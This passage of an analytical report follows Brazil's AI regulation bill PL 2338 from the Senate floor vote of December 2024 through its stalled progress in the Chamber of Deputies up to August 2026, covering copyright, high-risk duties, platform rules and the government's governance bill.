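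Both sides probably had reason to fear a vote. Costa had just made the copyright request awkward for the right by asking whether the rules wouldn't also protect gospel singers, country musicians and the writers of books for particular audiences. The left could have lost a chapter that it and the artists considered essential. On the children's amendment, opponents of platform regulation would have had to vote against something presented as child protection, under their own names if there was a roll call. Damares said the amendment's supporters had come under a lot of pressure that day. She accepted its withdrawal because another bill on protecting children online, PL 2628/2022, had already gone to the Chamber, and she joked about hearing herself praise the Workers' Party.

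No party asked for a separate vote on Costa's amendments to restore the platform rules. Randolfe had said in committee that he would contest the rules' removal when the bill reached the floor, but he did not speak on the 10th. Pacheco called his name when his turn came, after the vote, and got no answer.

### The change to article 44

Amin obtained the only change to the text that day. Article 44 of the committee's text established the SIA, the national system for regulating AI. Amin objected that only the President of the Republic may propose the creation of public bodies. He cited article 84 of the Constitution, though article 61 covers who may introduce such bills. Gomes agreed to reword article 44 so that the executive branch "is authorised to establish" the system.

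The objection was debatable, because the SIA brings together existing bodies, but the bill does give those bodies new duties, and someone could have challenged it in court on that ground. The new wording authorises the president to set up the system but allows a president not to, even though much of the bill depends on regulators acting together. It also may not remove the legal problem entirely, since Congress would still have designed the system.

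Amin disliked the SIA. He said the acronym made him think he was watching the birth of Orwell's Big Brother, "naked, toothless" and still an atheist. He also gave Gomes a list of uses he wanted excluded from the high-risk category, such as narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work for an assessment, and improving the result of something a person has already done. Several of these closely follow exemptions in the European Union's AI Act. Gomes said he accepted the suggestions and would work them into the text. But the only change the chair read out before the vote was the one to article 44, and no other appears in the procedural record.

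### The case against the bill

Girão was the only opponent to explain his position at length before the vote. He said that specialists had told him the framework was among the most backward in the world, that red tape would drive start-ups and investment to friendlier countries, and that its copyright rules were the most restrictive anywhere. He considered the high-risk category so vague that a government could use it to interfere with online content, which he called disguised censorship. He also complained that senators had not seen the final text with that day's changes.

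Parts of this were out of date or exaggerated. The committee had already taken recommendation systems off the high-risk list and, in article 77, left the regulation of online speech to other laws. Girão said the bill would prohibit mining public data and cited medical research as an example of what mining makes possible, but the bill's copyright rules exempt non-commercial research. His worry about start-ups was more substantial, and several senators who accepted the bill shared it. His complaint about the final text was also more substantial, although the change to article 44 was short enough to explain aloud.

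Carlos Viana replied that the bill contained "not a line" of censorship. His account of the negotiations favoured the opposition more than anything he had said in committee. He said that when it seemed the bill might regulate social networks, he had suspended the session so that Gomes could remove the disputed points, because he agreed with those who objected. He gave no date, but the postponement of 3 December fits best. He also argued that the law should oblige AI developers to make their systems remove content that encourages teenagers to kill themselves, although the provisions he had helped to remove were the ones closest to that aim.

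### The symbolic vote

Pacheco had left the chair during Girão's speech, so Weverton, a senator from Maranhão, conducted the vote. He asked those in favour to stay as they were, named Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão as voting against, and declared the substitute approved. Cleitinho and Mourão, both of Republicanos, gave no reasons for their votes.

Congresso em Foco reported the same three names. The official record lists four, because Magno Malta, of the Liberal Party, asked for his dissent to be recorded a few minutes later. He saw merit in the bill but feared the SIA because, in his experience, Brazil's agencies failed to enforce existing rules.

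Nobody spoke or offered an amendment in the supplementary round, so the Senate adopted the text without a second vote. The bill could then go to the Chamber of Deputies. Seven related bills went to the archive, including the Chamber's PL 21/2020.

Only four of the 81 senators were recorded as opposed, but the vote was symbolic, so it did not distinguish supporters from senators who were absent or stayed silent. Nobody asked for a roll call. The vote also does not show what supporters thought they were supporting. Costa voted yes but regretted that social networks were not in the high-risk class. Eliziane Gama, of Pacheco's party, praised the bill for requiring human review where automation affects workers' rights, shortly after Gomes had rejected Costa's amendment to guarantee such review for dismissals. Izalci Lucas, who spoke after the vote, said the removal of several points had made the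 agreement possible, but he still feared serious trouble if developers had to pay retroactively for copyrighted works.

Marcos Pontes welcomed the result too, but spent most of his speech on the bill's weaknesses. He said a fixed text would age quickly. If the law overstated the risk of a use of AI, he argued, small Brazilian firms would suffer most, because large technology companies could operate elsewhere. He also said the new system might clash with regulators such as those for health and telecommunications. On copyright, he suggested letting each author mark a work as free or paid for training, and he expected the free works to spread much further.

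### First reactions

Gomes spoke again after the vote. He thanked ministers in Lula's government, including Fernando Haddad and Ricardo Lewandowski, and opposition leaders such as Flávio Bolsonaro. He also credited Marcos Rogério with negotiating for the Liberal Party. He said that some people called the process rushed, but that outside Congress the law always arrives after people need it. He hoped that by the time the bill returned to the Senate he would have won over the "three colleagues or four" who disagreed, and promised to start persuading people the next day.

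Pacheco, back in the chair, spoke briefly. He thanked Gomes and Viana, Pontes for standing in during Viana's leave, and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva for leading the jurists. He also thanked the senators who gave up their turn to speak so the vote could go ahead. Alessandro Vieira, who wrote PL 2628, then urged the Chamber to act on that bill, and Pacheco promised to raise it with the Chamber's president.

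Paula Lavigne and other artists were in the Senate to see the vote. Congresso em Foco noted that a group she led had met Pacheco and Randolfe to defend the copyright rules. The outlet said the Senate had approved the "base text", which usually means votes on separate provisions are still to come, but none remained because all the requests for them had been withdrawn.

MundoCoop, which covers cooperatives, pointed out that Gomes belongs to the cooperatives' caucus in Congress. It reported that Sistema OCB, the national organisation of cooperatives, had followed the bill because AI significantly affects the sector.

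## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies since the Senate vote

The Senate took more than three months to send the bill to the Chamber. The Senate's procedural record shows that staff attached the revised text on 19 December 2024, but the letter sending it to the Chamber is dated 17 March 2025. Gomes had told senators they would discuss the bill again in the first half of 2025. At the end of August 2026, the deputies had still not voted on it.

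Both houses changed leadership on 1 February 2025. Davi Alcolumbre succeeded Pacheco as president of the Senate, Gomes became its first vice-president, and Hugo Motta became president of the Chamber.

### What the deputies can do with it

Under article 65 of the Constitution, the bill would go to President Lula if the Chamber approved it without changes, be shelved if the Chamber rejected it, and return to the Senate if the Chamber amended it. Under the Senate's rules, a substitute from the Chamber is treated as a series of amendments. Senators can accept or reject parts of it, but they cannot write new wording.

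If the deputies deleted the payment that AI companies would owe for training on protected works, senators could restore it by rejecting the deletion, but they couldn't write a third version, such as one with a lower payment. This gives the Chamber a reason to settle disputed points with the Senate before voting.

### The special committee

Motta created a special committee for the bill on 6 May 2025, according to Congresso em Foco (2025). Luísa Canziani, of Pacheco's party, would chair it, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of Progressistas, would be rapporteur. Such committees normally have 40 plenary sessions to finish their work, but the Chamber can extend the deadline. Canziani told Congresso em Foco the next day that she wanted a more technical and diverse debate that included developers and businesses.

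The committee first met on 20 May. Its vice-chairs came from Novo, the Workers' Party and the Liberal Party, according to the blog of the company Brownpipe, so critics and supporters of the Senate text shared the leadership. A week later, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled ten hearings by 9 September, then regional and international seminars, a report by 25 November, and a vote in November or December.

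The hearings finished three weeks late. In *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, a study for Data Privacy Brasil, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) count twelve hearings between May and 30 September. The first was an internal meeting about the timetable, so outside witnesses spoke at the other eleven. The list also seems to omit a public hearing on 10 September, which is recorded in Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025).

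By the study's figures, business supplied 33.1 percent of the speakers, government 27.7 percent, civil society 21.6 percent and academia 15 percent, although the same method gives 17.6 percent for academia. These are averages of the percentages at each hearing, so a small hearing counts as much as a large one. The mix varied widely by subject. Business provided two thirds of the speakers on competitiveness, where civil society had none, while civil society provided four fifths at the second hearing on copyright. The study did not examine whether groups classed as civil society were speaking for companies.

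The seminars began on 10 October. Canziani said they would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil, a topic not closely related to the disputed clauses. According to *Informação Técnica*, by the legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes, one seminar took place in Fortaleza on 24 November, the day before the report was due. Ribeiro had said the committee would vote before the recess, but the year ended without a vote, as Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported.

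### Copyright

Copyright was one of the most heated topics at the hearings. The cultural and publishing sectors wanted the deputies to keep the Senate's copyright chapter, including its payment for works used in training. Most technology companies replied that licensing so much material in advance was impractical and would make innovation unviable. They proposed that rights holders opt out electronically through robots.txt, a website file listing pages that automated crawlers should not access. Any payment would depend on the commercial use of a system's output or go through a collective scheme.

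The two sides disagree less about permission than they appear to. The Senate text already lets rights holders forbid the use of their works and negotiate collectively. The main disagreement is whether a company must pay rights holders for the training itself.

Under the Senate text, a company that trains a commercial music generator on a Brazilian songwriter's catalogue owes her for the training even if nobody ever buys the music. Under the companies' proposal, it would owe her only once the output earned money, and someone would then have to work out how much of a given tune came from her songs, which looks very hard. The robots.txt opt-out also suits a newspaper much better than a songwriter whose recordings are on other people's sites, because a website's owner controls that file.

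The companies still have a point about licences, because a large model may draw on the work of millions of people, many of whom don't belong to any association that could negotiate for them.

Some specialists argued that training does not infringe copyright if it does not use individual works. They presumably meant works that a system reproduces, since training involves copying individual works anyway. They also feared that paying creators under the traditional model would cause legal uncertainty and drive investment away. Others wanted developers to keep a record of everything used in training, which would go further than the published summary the Senate text requires.

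### High-risk duties

Several speakers thought the bill's risk categories were too vague. They said companies could not be sure what counted as "excessive risk". They also said each sector should have its own rules, because the risks of AI were too varied for one definition.

One proposal was to set separate rules for general-purpose models and the products built on them, by analogy with engines and cars. The Senate text partly does this by placing extra obligations on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Business representatives also suggested a safe harbour, under which a company that follows international technical standards would be presumed to comply with the law. This would make compliance cheaper and more predictable. But an international standard may not cover a problem that concerns a Brazilian regulator, such as a hiring system that works badly for applicants from one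 region.

Some public bodies wanted lighter rules for small municipalities, and one proposal would treat AI in public services as high-risk only where it acts with a high degree of autonomy. Gomes objected to a similar exemption for the courts on the grounds that supervisors can trust a machine too much, and the same objection applies here. In health, one proposal was stricter than the Senate text and would allow AI only after formal proof that it works clinically.

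Supporters of regulation answered that clear rules make people trust AI and give investors certainty, and cited cases of algorithmic discrimination. Rodrigues and colleagues add that there is no sign of well-designed regulation harming innovation, but they cite no evidence. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, also took part in the debate, sending the committee its own proposals in September 2025, published as *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

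While the special committee's work dragged on, the Chamber's science and technology committee started approving smaller bills on the same subject. In June 2026 it approved one on the rights of AI consumers, which includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of data, and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The committee also approved PL 6706/25, which would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026).

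Neither approval makes a law, but if both bills were enacted, a rejected university applicant might have two rights to human review, each with its own conditions. Marcelo Senise, who heads an institute on AI regulation, told Correio Braziliense that deputies had introduced more than 230 bills on AI and that all should go through one committee to avoid a patchwork of laws.

### Online platforms

The Senate had taken recommendation systems off the high-risk list and, in article 77, left online content to other legislation. None of the eleven hearings listed by Data Privacy Brasil focused on platforms, although the study mentions information integrity among the subjects discussed. The larger changes came from outside the committee.

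On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court decided the case that had worried Marcos Rogério. It held, by eight votes to three, that the Marco Civil's rule on platform liability was partly unconstitutional. A platform can now owe damages if it ignores a notice that a post is unlawful, even without a court order to remove it. Liability for offences against a person's honour, such as defamation, still requires a court order. The Court presumes that platforms are liable for unlawful advertisements, paid boosts and posts spread by bot networks. It also expects platforms to prevent the mass circulation of the most serious material, including incitement to suicide and child sexual abuse. These rules apply until Congress passes its own.

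Rodrigo Cunha had predicted in committee that the courts would fill any gap Congress left, and the Court did so with this ruling. But its rules deal mostly with unlawful posts, so they do little for a teenager whose feed fills up with extreme but legal dieting videos. The item that Gomes deleted from article 14 would have made companies assess their recommendation algorithms in advance, including the harm those algorithms can do with lawful material.

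Law 15.211, which protects children online, comes closer to that case. Lula signed it on 17 September 2025. It began as PL 2628/2022, the bill Damares Alves had pointed to on the Senate floor. Under the law, services that minors are likely to use must take reasonable steps, from the design stage onwards, to avoid exposing them to harmful material or recommending it to them. The law is also the kind of specific statute that article 77 calls for, so the two texts are fairly compatible.

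Both changes probably weaken the case for reopening the question in PL 2338. The left has recovered part of what it gave up, at least for minors, without renegotiating the Senate's agreement, but adults have no comparable protection from recommendation systems.

Correio Braziliense raised a different worry, that the lack of an AI law would leave the 2026 elections exposed to deepfakes. The electoral court had already banned deepfakes in campaigns and required notices on AI-generated material. According to the same article, changes to the electoral process must become law at least a year before the vote, a deadline that passed on 4 October 2025. New electoral rules in the bill would have come too late even if the committee had kept to its timetable.

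### The SIA and the government's own bill

On 8 December 2025 Lula sent Congress a bill on AI governance, PL 6237/2025. It mainly divides the work of AI governance among public bodies and depends on PL 2338 for most of the duties those bodies would enforce. This makes it narrower than the sweeping proposal to regulate AI that Baumert (2025) described in *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*.

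The government had a legal reason to send its own bill. CGI.br (2026), the committee that coordinates Brazil's internet governance, explains in a technical note that the bill was meant to avoid a defect of initiative. Esperidião Amin had objected on the Senate floor that only the President may propose such bodies, and the government evidently did not want to rely on Gomes's rewording of article 44. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025), the government was more diplomatic in its official statement of reasons, saying that Congress is already examining PL 2338 and that the executive must be ready to implement whichever model Congress adopts.

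The bill keeps the name SIA but puts a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) in charge instead of the ANPD, according to the government's text as reproduced in *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025). The heads of up to five ministries would sit on the council with the head of the ANPD. The council would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and the sector regulators to implement, and would take on responsibility for guidelines about AI's effects on workers.

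The ANPD would still have substantial powers:

- It would issue binding general rules, for example on the format of impact assessments and on reporting serious incidents.
- It would regulate AI directly in any activity that has no regulator of its own, as in the Senate text.
- It would publish a single list of high-risk uses, showing which regulator is responsible for each.

The list of high-risk uses also remains open. If a ministry wanted to add AI systems for setting rents, for example, the council could require the responsible regulator to open a review. The regulator would make the decision after an impact analysis and public participation, and would have to give companies a transition period. The criteria for listing a use include harm to fundamental rights, health and children's development. They do not mention information integrity or the democratic process, so the government did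 not use its bill to restore what its allies had conceded in the Senate.

Some provisions could burden companies. A sector regulator could require a qualified professional to take responsibility for a high-risk system before it goes on the market. The competition authority could order developers of such systems to give it access to their training data when it investigates concrete signs of an offence. Businesses would, however, gain seats on an advisory committee, whereas Gomes had refused employers' confederations seats on the SIA.

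The council is the most debatable part. It's reasonable for ministers, who answer to an elected president, to set national policy. But regulators could waive or relax duties under the council's guidelines, which would give ministers some influence over how strictly the law applies, including to systems their own ministries use. The Senate's arrangement keeps day-to-day regulation further from the cabinet.

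At the hearings, before the government sent its bill, speakers disagreed about whether Brazil needed a new regulator. Supporters of a new regulator feared that making the ANPD responsible for AI would overload it and duplicate the work of other agencies. Opponents thought it cheaper and legally safer to use the ANPD and the telecommunications agency, Anatel. The ANPD has since become busier because it also enforces the children's law, but it has gained the status of a regulatory agency. In November, CGI.br said that PL 2338 was a good starting point but needed adjustments. It later welcomed the collaborative design of both bills and asked for a seat on the advisory committee that includes civil society.

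Ribeiro said in December that he would incorporate the government's bill, PL 6237, into his own text. This would simplify matters, because the deputies would otherwise have the final say on PL 6237, which began in the Chamber, but not on PL 2338. Incorporation is less certain to fully cure the defect of initiative, since the combined text would still formally be a senator's bill.

### The postponements of 2026

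In December 2025 Ribeiro expected to finish his text within days, but six months later he was still working on it. At a forum in Lisbon in early June 2026 he argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests a law that can adapt as the technology changes, which would address Marcos Pontes's complaint that a fixed text ages quickly.

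A vote then seemed close. On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the week's main subjects in Congress. Two days later, Motta ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) quotes him giving three reasons: Ribeiro's report was unfinished, the Chamber's agenda was blocked, and talks with the Senate were continuing. A blocked agenda usually means that deputies must first vote on overdue urgent business, so that obstacle tends to be temporary. The other two were more serious, because Motta could hardly agree with the Senate on an unfinished text.

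Ribeiro also changed his mind about including Redata, a special tax regime for data centres. In December he planned to include it. By 17 June he had ruled this out and was asking Congress to give priority to a separate bill, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Gomes had likewise kept Viana's duty-free zones out of the Senate text. Leaving out tax incentives removes one possible source of conflict, but also something that might have won business support.

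Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections. It said companies faced a regulatory vacuum, which is an exaggeration. Data protection law, the children's law and the electoral court's rules all applied to AI already, though none of them sets general duties for high-risk systems. On 25 August, during the campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur. He was presenting the digital economy as an opportunity Brazil must not miss.

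The deputies' current term ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's rules shelve many unfinished bills at that point but exempt those from the Senate, so PL 2338 would survive without a vote. The special committee would cease to exist, and the new Chamber would have to appoint another or take the bill directly to the floor. Senators Gomes, Pacheco, Viana, Marcos Rogério, Randolfe Rodrigues, Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho were all elected in 2018 to eight-year terms that end on the same day. If the bill returns to the Senate after that, only those who have been re-elected will be there to defend the agreement they made.
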